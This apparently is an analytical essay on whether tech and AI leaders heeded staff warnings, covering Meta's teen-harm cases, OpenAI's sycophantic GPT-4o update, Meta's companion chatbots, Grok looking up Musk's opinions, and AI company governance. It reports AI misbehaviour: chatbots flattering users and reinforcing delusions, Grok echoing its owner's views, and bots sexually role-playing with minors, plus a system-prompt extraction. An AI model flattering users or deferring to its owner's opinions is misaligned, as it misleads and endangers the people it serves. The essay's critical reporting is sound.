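Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that he starts from a "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable to them. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also use something more because it is addictive. Zuckerberg answered that this could be true but didn't apply to his products.

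### What users do and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited about 800 users in February 2023, the same month as the Musk episode. For each user, they collected the first ten or so posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had chosen and the first ten that the user would have seen in chronological order. Participants reported what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

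Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political posts and 38% of the chronological feed's. Users felt worse about their political opponents afterwards. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but liked its political posts no better than those in the chronological feed.

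So Zuckerberg's assumption is roughly right for much of a feed, but it is wrong for some of the content that most affects people who never open the app. For example, a quarrel that one user can't resist joining adds to the hostility that everyone else lives with.

Milli and colleagues also reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, and anger and hostility fell. But people mostly said they wanted fewer posts from the other side, so the new feed might have closed them off from their opponents. When asked what they want, people may also describe the reader they would like to be. The study covered one platform, a few weeks and the top of the feed. It makes a good case for adding users' judgements to the score and a weaker one for replacing engagement altogether, and someone would still have to choose how much weight those judgements get.

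Meta had its own evidence of the same gap. In one internal survey cited in the brief, 56% of teenage Instagram users said they had difficulty managing how much time they spent on social media.

### The cosmetic-surgery filters

Some Instagram filters alter faces in photos and videos to imitate plastic surgery. Meta temporarily banned these filters after outsiders raised concerns about girls' mental health. Zuckerberg vetoed a staff proposal to make the ban permanent, according to a lawsuit by more than 30 states (Fortune, 2023).

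The Washington State Office of the Attorney General summarises the states' account of the 2020 decision. Zuckerberg received documents about the company's consultation with experts, and Instagram's head of public policy wrote to him that the experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". He cancelled a meeting on the subject, then rejected the ban and called the concerns "paternalistic". A vice president of product design replied that she would support his decision but wanted to say "for the record" that it was the wrong one given the risks.

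News reports differ on who the experts were. The Associated Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) describes 18 external experts, all of whom raised concerns. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*, writes that Meta "convened its own panel of 18 experts", which sounds like a group of employees. The court filings suggest the experts were outsiders working at Meta's request. The multistate complaint refers to "21 independent experts around the world", and a complaint by the State of Tennessee calls them "Meta's retained experts". None of these accounts explains why the counts differ.

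Experts whom a company retains have some reason to please it. These experts told Meta something it presumably didn't want to hear, which makes their agreement more convincing. The complaint says that experts inside the company also had concerns, according to Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’*. *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears* (Hughes, 2026) reports emails from 2020 in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront Zuckerberg.

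Zuckerberg argues that the evidence of harm was too weak to justify limiting what people could express. He told the Los Angeles jury that he has a "high bar" for blocking features on those grounds. He presented the outcome as a compromise in which Meta would let people use such filters but wouldn't make or recommend any itself. The states' complaint quotes him as saying he had seen "no data" of harm and a "clear demand" for the filters.

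He may have been right about the data in a narrow sense, because a panel's opinion isn't an experiment. But a company can measure demand within days, while harm to a teenager's body image might take years to show up. A rule of waiting for data will therefore tend to favour whatever people already click on.

How high the bar ought to be depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the filters are harmful, H the net harm if they are, and B the benefit of keeping them if they aren't. A ban does more good than harm on average when pH is larger than (1 − p)B, which means when

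p > B ÷ (B + H)

If a harmful filter would do four times as much harm as a needless ban, a 20% chance that the filter is harmful is enough to justify banning it. Requiring strong evidence makes sense only if a needless ban would do much more harm than a harmful filter. Zuckerberg could argue that it would, since a company that bans things on suspicion will end up banning a lot of harmless expression. That argument is much stronger for adults than for 13-year-olds. The warnings were particularly about the young, and "paternalistic" is a weak objection to protecting children.

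Written warnings from several senior people reached the leader before he decided, so the record shows the kind of failure fairly clearly, which is unusual for product decisions. A better channel for bad news would not have changed the outcome, but the outcome might have been different if he had attended the meeting.

### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case about children's mental health and sexual exploitation on its platforms. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used both products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The Los Angeles jurors voted 10–2 that both companies knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*. Meta responded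 that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

The Los Angeles judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). In August a New Mexico judge added $567 million and ordered changes to the products. These include restrictions on AI chatbots, warnings on the platforms, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18 (Huamani and Schuettler, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). The order covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

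A larger case, in which four states led a coalition of 29, opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted about a week. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta settled with 47 states before Zuckerberg could testify. The settlement spared him questions under oath about the same decisions and left the judge and jury with nothing to decide.

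When the states announced the settlement, which still needed a court's approval, the headline figure was $17 billion, though Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion. Spread over ten years, $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The changes to the product may matter more. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either one. The California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists a ban on cosmetic-procedure filters for under-18s and an option to have a feed that isn't personalised, in which Meta's weights no longer determine what comes first.

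The verdicts are evidence of what Meta knew as a company, but they don't establish what Zuckerberg personally believed. The emails are better evidence of his decisions than the damages are. The verdicts also don't prove that social media harms teenagers in general. The Los Angeles jury considered one person's history, and two of the twelve jurors disagreed.

### Would another leader have chosen the same thing?

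Meta sells advertising, which it can show only to people using its platforms, and TikTok was taking its younger users. Perhaps anyone in charge would have ended up with much the same objective, and Zuckerberg's opinions mattered little.

A good deal of evidence suggests that competition also shapes what a platform optimises. The school districts make nearly the same accusations against TikTok, Snap and YouTube as against Meta, that they targeted children and neglected their safety, although the companies have had different leaders, owners and cultures. Meta documents from 2018 describe TikTok as an existential threat. MLex reports that Zuckerberg pressed Mosseri that year to meet Wall Street's expectations, and that Mosseri later testified, "If you're not growing, you're slowly dying." Meta then rushed out Reels, its own feed of short videos. A former employee testified that the launch didn't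 best protect Instagram's youngest users.

Meta had a long-term financial motive to attract and keep teenagers, although Zuckerberg has said they bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue. Its staff estimated that someone who joined Facebook at 13 was worth about $350 over a lifetime, more than someone who joined later in their teens, because early users stayed. In 2018 they put the present value of the teenagers the company was losing at around $12 billion.

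It isn't clear which metric makes a company the most money, though. Tessa Lyons, a vice president at Instagram, told a Tennessee jury that the company doesn't optimise for time because its ads would be less lucrative if it did, according to MLex (2026). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta makes no money from people who step away from the product. Both can be right, because a company needs people to use its product but may earn more from one hour in which they are interested than from two in which they are barely paying attention. A business could therefore accept a range of objectives, and someone has to choose among them.

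Facebook's experience suggests that the range is fairly wide. After Zuckerberg gave up 50 million hours of daily use, the company's revenue still grew by more than a third in 2018. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in The Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a ‘Like’* that Facebook also cut the weight of the angry-face reaction to zero, after staff had argued over the change for years. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site didn't fall, so a real loss of business wasn't what had held the change back.

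Comparing Zuckerberg with his own executives is more useful than comparing companies. The executives who wanted to keep the filter ban worked for the same firm, in the same market, and also had shares and bonuses to think about. They looked at the same expert advice and reached the opposite conclusion. If competition had dictated the decision, we would expect it to have swayed them too. They might still have decided differently if they had been responsible for the whole company, since it is easier to recommend caution than to accept its consequences.

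Market pressure barely explains Twitter's rule putting Musk's posts above everyone else's. Advertisers gained nothing from it, and no competitor was doing the same. A different owner might have cut staff and pursued engagement just as hard, but would have had no reason to multiply Musk's score.

Zuckerberg is also badly placed to blame the market. He controls most of Meta's votes and shareholders can't remove him, so he had more freedom than almost any other chief executive to accept lower growth in exchange for a safer product. He also told the Los Angeles jury, "I don't care about what happens in terms of the next quarter". He meant this as a defence against the charge of greed, and it may well be sincere.

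Competition does make some changes much harder for one company to adopt alone. As Meta pointed out when it announced the settlement, a teenager who reaches a limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The settlement therefore makes about 30% of the money depend on YouTube and TikTok making matching payments and adopting their own limits. If they sign up, Meta's daily limit falls from two hours to one. Similarly, the students in Bursztyn's study would pay to leave TikTok only if everyone else left too. For daily limits, a rule that covers every platform would probably do more than a wiser chief executive at one of them.

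The cosmetic-surgery filters are different because nothing about the market prevented Meta from stopping teenagers from using them in 2020. By its own account, Meta did this before the settlement required it, and it did so while TikTok was still competing for the same teenagers.

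## When AI products went wrong, had the leaders been warned?

In March 2025, about a month before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began getting strange e-mails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

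So Altman did hear directly from affected people. But their e-mails concerned an earlier version of the model and didn't show how many others were having similar conversations. OpenAI couldn't easily find out either, because its investigators searched chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

### How training came to favour flattery

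OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring replies the model writes and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. As with Facebook's feed, somebody has to decide how much each signal counts. According to OpenAI, its main signal had limited sycophancy. The April update weakened that signal's influence by adding a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and making several other changes.

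Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The main signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users prefer the flattery, so the thumbs signal gives the candid reply 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share s of the total, then

score = (1 − s) × main signal + s × thumbs signal

| Share from thumbs | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
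|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 12% | 0.76 | 0.64 | Candid |
| 36% | 0.69 | 0.71 | Flattering |

The flattering reply wins once s exceeds one third. These figures are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own, but they illustrate how changes that look harmless separately can cause trouble together. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. If three changes each shift the balance by 12 percentage points, the candid reply still wins after any one or two of them but loses after all three.

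### Why the A/B test looked good

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and ran A/B tests on the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out. Users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it each day, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The test was a poor check on flattery because it measured much the same thing that training had increased. Users' clicks had helped to shape the model and were also among the test results. A company that trains a model to please people and then tests whether it pleases them will usually get a positive result, but the experiments with sycophantic chatbots found that people can rate a reply highly and be worse off for reading it.

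Daily return visits have a similar weakness as a measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, hired a company to track usage in early 2023, when some colleagues saw no reason to care how many people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure. OpenAI's spokesperson argues that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is close to what Zuckerberg assumed about Instagram.

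OpenAI had some evidence against treating heavy use of ChatGPT as a sign that users were doing well. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the result doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes.

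Averages also hide rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that around 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000, that would be about seven people. If a flattering model made all seven much worse but also brought them back every day, the average rating would barely change and the return rate would go up.

### A hunch or a warning?

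Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the hands-on tests in which the update, HH, felt "slightly off". OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in those tests, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to shower the user with praise. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

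OpenAI overruled a correct diagnosis if its testers said that the model flattered people, but it misjudged weak evidence if they could say only that something felt wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel before they describe the launch decision, but they don't date it. OpenAI's statement covers only its hands-on testing, so it could be accurate even if the team was discussing sycophancy elsewhere. Dated messages from the channel would show whether the team discussed sycophancy there before the launch decision.

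The people who approved the launch knew that the testers had doubts, because OpenAI says it weighed those doubts against the A/B results. It isn't clear whether Altman was one of them. On the day of the release he posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", so he either hadn't heard the doubts or didn't share them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asked who had authorised the release, and later reporting in The New York Times doesn't name anyone.

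The main problem in this case was poor measurement, though decision-makers also gave too little weight to a warning they heard. They could have measured sycophancy better. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged flattery. OpenAI had been working on its own tests but had not made them part of the launch process.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was favoring automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of its human testers. OpenAI's promised changes mostly address that. It said it would add sycophancy tests, treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised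 to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight when using feedback. But as Georgetown Law pointed out that July, OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. HH, the withdrawn version, was the default for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain most of those cases.

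GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. Two months later Turley told all staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Sycophancy tests can rule out the worst versions of a model, but a goal like that still pushes staff towards whichever remaining version people return to most.

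### Meta's AI companions

In early 2024, Meta released AI chatbots that users could treat as companions. Zuckerberg approved minors' access to them even though safety staff had warned that the chatbots were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*. The evidence is internal emails and messages that became public in January 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, which led to a $375 million verdict that March.

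Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) reports that in January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to romantic AI characters under 18 for adults to talk to, writing that creating them was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them.

In February an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that the companions shouldn't have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults shouldn't use under-18 characters for romance. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to explain its policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship". He also wanted to let adults have racier conversations.

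In March two employees discussed Zuckerberg's decision to reject parental controls. One wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, citing his decision. They also mentioned that colleagues were working on romantic chatbots for users under 18. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global policy until early 2025, also thought the approach unwise, and worried in an e-mail that teenagers could end up using the companions mainly for sexual interactions.

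Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state's attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". He added that even these documents show Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic ones. Stone has a point, because Zuckerberg seems to have agreed with Sinha and Davis about underage characters. But his reply doesn't address parental controls. Letting parents turn a chatbot off gives them a choice, so a principle of "choice and non-censorship" is a poor explanation for refusing to let them.

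Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages or memos. The report that he refused parental controls seems to have passed from him to the generative AI leaders, then to an employee, and then to a colleague. It could be wrong, because managers sometimes invoke the boss to end an argument, and may present a guess about what the boss wants as a decision. However, Meta did not deny it in the statements quoted by Reuters and by Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. The meeting summary is better evidence of what he thought, because it was written as a record of the discussion.

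If the messages are accurate, the leader in this case overruled his staff. A better channel for bad news would have made little difference, because the request for parental controls had reached him. Metrics don't seem to have misled anyone either, since Sinha objected to the product's purpose, which nobody needed usage data to judge.

Meta's chatbots later went beyond even the limits that Zuckerberg reportedly wanted. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that they engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages and included sexualised underage characters. That August, Reuters reported that internal guidelines listed romantic or sensual conversations with a child as "acceptable". OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation* (2025), an AI-written summary, says Meta's legal and ethics teams approved these rules. Meta changed the rules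 and said the approval had been an error.

Staff may have remembered the instruction to be less restrictive better than its exceptions. Anyone drafting detailed rules would have known that the boss had found an earlier proposal too strict. Chatbots also break their rules, so some of the behaviour the newspaper found may have been a technical failure.

Meta announced plans for new parental controls in October 2025. In January 2026, 22 months after the two employees' exchange and the week before the documents became public, it stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until the controls were ready. Meta's spokesperson pointed out that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AIs on Instagram, but this didn't let parents stop the chats.

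### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

Elon Musk's company xAI released a new version of its chatbot, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own, which surprised some experts, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on the first attempt, two days after the release. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then searched Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok looked up its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

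Willison got Grok to reveal its *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model before each conversation. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy, and nothing in it told Grok to follow Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long comparison of the arguments. He concluded that the behaviour was probably unintended, and that the model had reasoned from the facts that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI.

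xAI gave much the same explanation four days later, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The company said that when Grok was asked what it thinks, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". That line did not remove the tendency itself, but according to The Decoder (2025), xAI also promised to correct the underlying model.

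Grok behaved rather like the analyst in Prendergast's model who finds out the boss's estimate and repeats it, though no pay was at stake and perhaps nobody at xAI wanted this result. The behavior was unusually easy to see because Grok displayed its searches. If a model learned its owner's opinions during training, users would see only the answer.

No evidence has emerged that anyone at xAI noticed the problem before the release or warned Musk about it. The most likely explanation is therefore a gap in testing, which would make this a case of mismeasurement. A tester who asked Grok 4 a few contested questions and read its reasoning would probably have found the problem, as users did within two days. But xAI explained the problem in a short social media post that didn't mention what the company had tested or who had approved the release, so this classification is much less certain than the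 one for OpenAI.

Musk's known preferences may also have affected what employees thought was worth reporting. He had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and days before Grok 4 was released, users reported that Grok's answers had moved to the political right. Fortune (2025) quotes an expert who attributed the shift to a change in the system prompt. Employees who had seen that shift might not have considered it a fault when the model consulted Musk's views.

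The company also had a recent warning. The previous model's prompt had included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company had removed it, apparently after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Willison found the same instruction in Grok 4's prompt.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. By noon in California the next day, Altman had promised on Reddit to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). All paying users had it again by 12 August. Altman conceded that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

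Social media makes it easy for a complaint from ordinary users to reach a chief executive in a day. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from the first nine days, and found that 38.6% of the replies among these posts were to Altman.

OpenAI's leaders knew that people became attached to models, but the strength of users' feeling still surprised them. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that the company had been tracking such attachment "for the past year or so". Alex Heath, who wrote Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup*, had dinner with Altman and other leaders at about that time and found them plainly taken aback. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Seems Really Confused About Why People Use ChatGPT*, Turley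 admitted that users' passion had "recalibrated me a bit".

The protesters were a small and unusually active group. Lai's 1,482 posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten busiest wrote 28.1% of them. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered eight months and 38 languages, and found 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts, an average of nearly ten each. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when the protest began, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, so there was about one protesting account for every 110,000 users. Many more people will have been unhappy without using the hashtag, and some complained on Reddit instead, but a leader can't tell how many from reading the replies on X.

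Users' reasons for wanting to keep the old model were more varied than the headlines about lost friends suggested. Of the posts in which Wu found an explicit reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its replies, and 29% users' rights. Lai found that complaints about rights were more common in posts that mentioned a loss of choice, but expressions of grief were not. This suggests that OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger by giving notice or leaving the old model available, even if GPT-5 was better.

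People whom GPT-4o harmed are much harder to find under the hashtag. Thirteen consolidated lawsuits include allegations that it isolated users, reinforced delusions or encouraged people who were suicidal. People who died can't post, and someone with delusions may believe that only the model understands them, so a protester could also be a victim. But a leader who considered only the lawsuits would miss people like the man quoted by Sources who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide.

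OpenAI responded to the loudest complaints much faster than to the March e-mails. It rolled back HH within days of users complaining and restored GPT-4o within a week for those who missed it. A default model that challenged users' delusions arrived about five months after the e-mails. Part of the delay was technical, because a company can switch an old model back on in hours, while a new one takes months to train. But OpenAI could have started looking for distress in users' chats sooner.

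The second removal went differently. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Wu's count of posts peaked around the retirement. Fortune (2026) reported that protesters flooded the live chat when Altman appeared on the podcast TBPN, and that a host told him "thousands of messages" were coming in.

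Altman had certainly heard the users who were defending the model, but OpenAI went ahead. By then it had adopted some of what they wanted, including controls for a chatbot's warmth, and it faced lawsuits over the model. Its refusal therefore looks easier to justify than the short notice. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" in August, but users got 15 days.

### The warnings that worked

These decisions became public because something went wrong. A leader who hears a warning and cancels a launch seldom ends up in court, and the company has no reason to publish a review.

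One apparent exception dates from 2020, when Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using OpenAI's technology. Many of its users had fallen in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger and others thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't establish that the warning caused the split, and they uncovered the story only because they were investigating the later harm.

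An invented example shows how much this selection can mislead. Suppose a company plans 1,000 launches and staff object to 300 of them. The leaders accept 200 of the objections and fix or cancel those products. They overrule the other 100, and 10 of those launches go badly wrong, as do 14 of the 700 that nobody objected to. Outsiders investigate the 24 failures and find an overruled warning in 10 of them, or 42%. They may conclude that the leaders tend to ignore their staff, though the leaders accepted two thirds of the objections, and 90 of the 100 launches that went ahead despite an objection did not go badly wrong.

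The objections in this example were still valuable, because a launch went wrong 10% of the time when leaders had overruled an objection and 2% of the time when nobody had objected. But outsiders can't calculate either figure from the failures alone, so they can't tell how often technology leaders ignore good advice. Looking only at failures weakens the evidence about a single decision much less. If Zuckerberg refused parental controls after his staff had asked for them, it doesn't matter how many of their other requests he granted.

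The available evidence also affects how each case looks. OpenAI wrote the first detailed account of its own failure and put most of the blame on its tests and metrics. New Mexico's lawyers chose the Meta documents, which point to a leader who overruled his staff. If the lawsuits over GPT-4o make OpenAI's internal messages public, that case may look more like Meta's.

None of these cases clearly involves a leader who never heard the warning, but such cases may be common and rarely become public. Lawyers trying to prove that a chief executive knew about a danger have little use for a memo that never reached the executive, and a company has little reason to publicise a warning that its own managers kept from its leaders.

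## Who can overrule the head of an AI company?

Mark Zuckerberg knew about his staff's warnings when he rejected a permanent ban on cosmetic-surgery filters, so only someone with authority over him could have changed the outcome. In most companies, the board of directors has that authority because it hires and dismisses the chief executive. Shareholders elect the board, usually with one vote per share. At Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic, however, founders hold more than half of the general shareholder votes. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors.

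### How a small stake becomes a majority

*Dual-class shares* are a share structure in which some shares carry many more votes than others. If founders own a fraction x of a company, and their shares carry k votes each while everyone else's carry one, then

founders' share of the votes = kx ÷ (kx + 1 − x)

If each of the founders' shares carries k votes and every other share carries one, founders who own a fraction x of the company have exactly half the votes when x = 1 ÷ (k + 1). With ten votes per founder share, x is one eleventh, or about 9.1%. For example, founders with 100 of a company's 1,100 shares would have 1,000 votes, and so would the owners of the other 1,000 shares.

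Zuckerberg's special shares in Meta carry ten votes each, and he has about 60% of the votes, according to the investment platform Webull. If nobody else held such shares, he could have that many votes while owning only about 13% of the company. A resolution that he opposed and every other shareholder supported would fail with about 40% of the vote. One that failed with 30% would have won about three quarters of the votes that weren't his, which is easy to miss in a news report of the result.

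Founders can lose this kind of control by raising money. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder holds 13 that carry ten votes each, while the other 87 carry one. If the company sells 50 new one-vote shares to pay for data centres, the founder's 130 votes fall from 60% of the total to 49%.

### Four companies compared

The four companies divide the formal powers as follows. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is included because it owns xAI, which makes Grok.

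| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who speaks for affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | The board, but Zuckerberg can replace the board | Zuckerberg | No trust or foundation |
| SpaceX | The board, but Musk can replace the board | Musk | No trust or foundation |
| OpenAI | The board, which the foundation appoints | The chief executive, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation and, from outside, state attorneys general |
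| Anthropic | The board, most of which an independent trust elects | Managers, under the board's supervision | The trust, indirectly |

Musk controlled nearly 85% of SpaceX's votes after the company went public in June 2026, according to Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. Zuckerberg has as much power over Meta's board with 60% of the votes, though Musk could sell more shares before losing control. Either board could vote to dismiss its chief executive, but he could then elect new directors and get the job back. Directors who know this have little reason to try, though they can still ask awkward questions or resign in public.

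### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's directors tried to overrule Altman on 17 November 2023, when they dismissed him, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Few boards had more formal power. OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its investors, the largest of which was Microsoft, had no vote on who sat on the board.

After OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave (Fortune, 2026), and Microsoft offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

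The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no good way to carry on without him. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, the same people would have built much the same models for a company without OpenAI's charitable mission. The staff's threat to leave could therefore sway even directors who cared only about the mission.

It is hard to tell how many employees sincerely wanted Altman back. The letter they signed was public, so each could see that most colleagues had signed, and a planned sale of employees' stakes depended on the company surviving. Workers in the Lyon experiment conformed with much less to gain. But the directors had to deal with the threat whatever the employees' reasons.

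An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, led to the dismissal. The case is therefore better evidence about whether a board can remove a chief executive than about whether it could block a release. Employees might have resisted a narrower decision less, since they are unlikely to resign en masse over a three-month delay. The board also gave almost no public explanation, and a dismissal with documented reasons and a successor ready might have lasted.

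Candour matters at the other companies too, because a board that relies on the chief executive for information can't overrule a decision it hasn't been told about, even if it has the votes.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

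The committee can overrule Altman's decision to launch without first winning a vote of the commercial board. This is the clearest power to stop a release at any of the four companies.

The foundation might not choose to halt a release. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks it would be "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation's wealth also depends on the company. If halting a release took $10 billion off the company's value, the foundation would lose $2.6 billion that it could have spent on charity.

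OpenAI has tried to keep some of its foundation's directors separate from its commercial board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board but can't vote there.

The attorney general's involvement is unusual because California's voters elect the attorney general, and nobody at OpenAI can dismiss one. This gives the public a way to influence the company, though it is slow and the terms could change. One expert told Fortune it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked to modify the October 2025 agreement because its structure was getting in the way of going public at a good price.

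### Anthropic's founders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a share structure more complicated than ordinary dual-class shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, describes a single "Class F" share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits, and issuing new shares doesn't dilute it.

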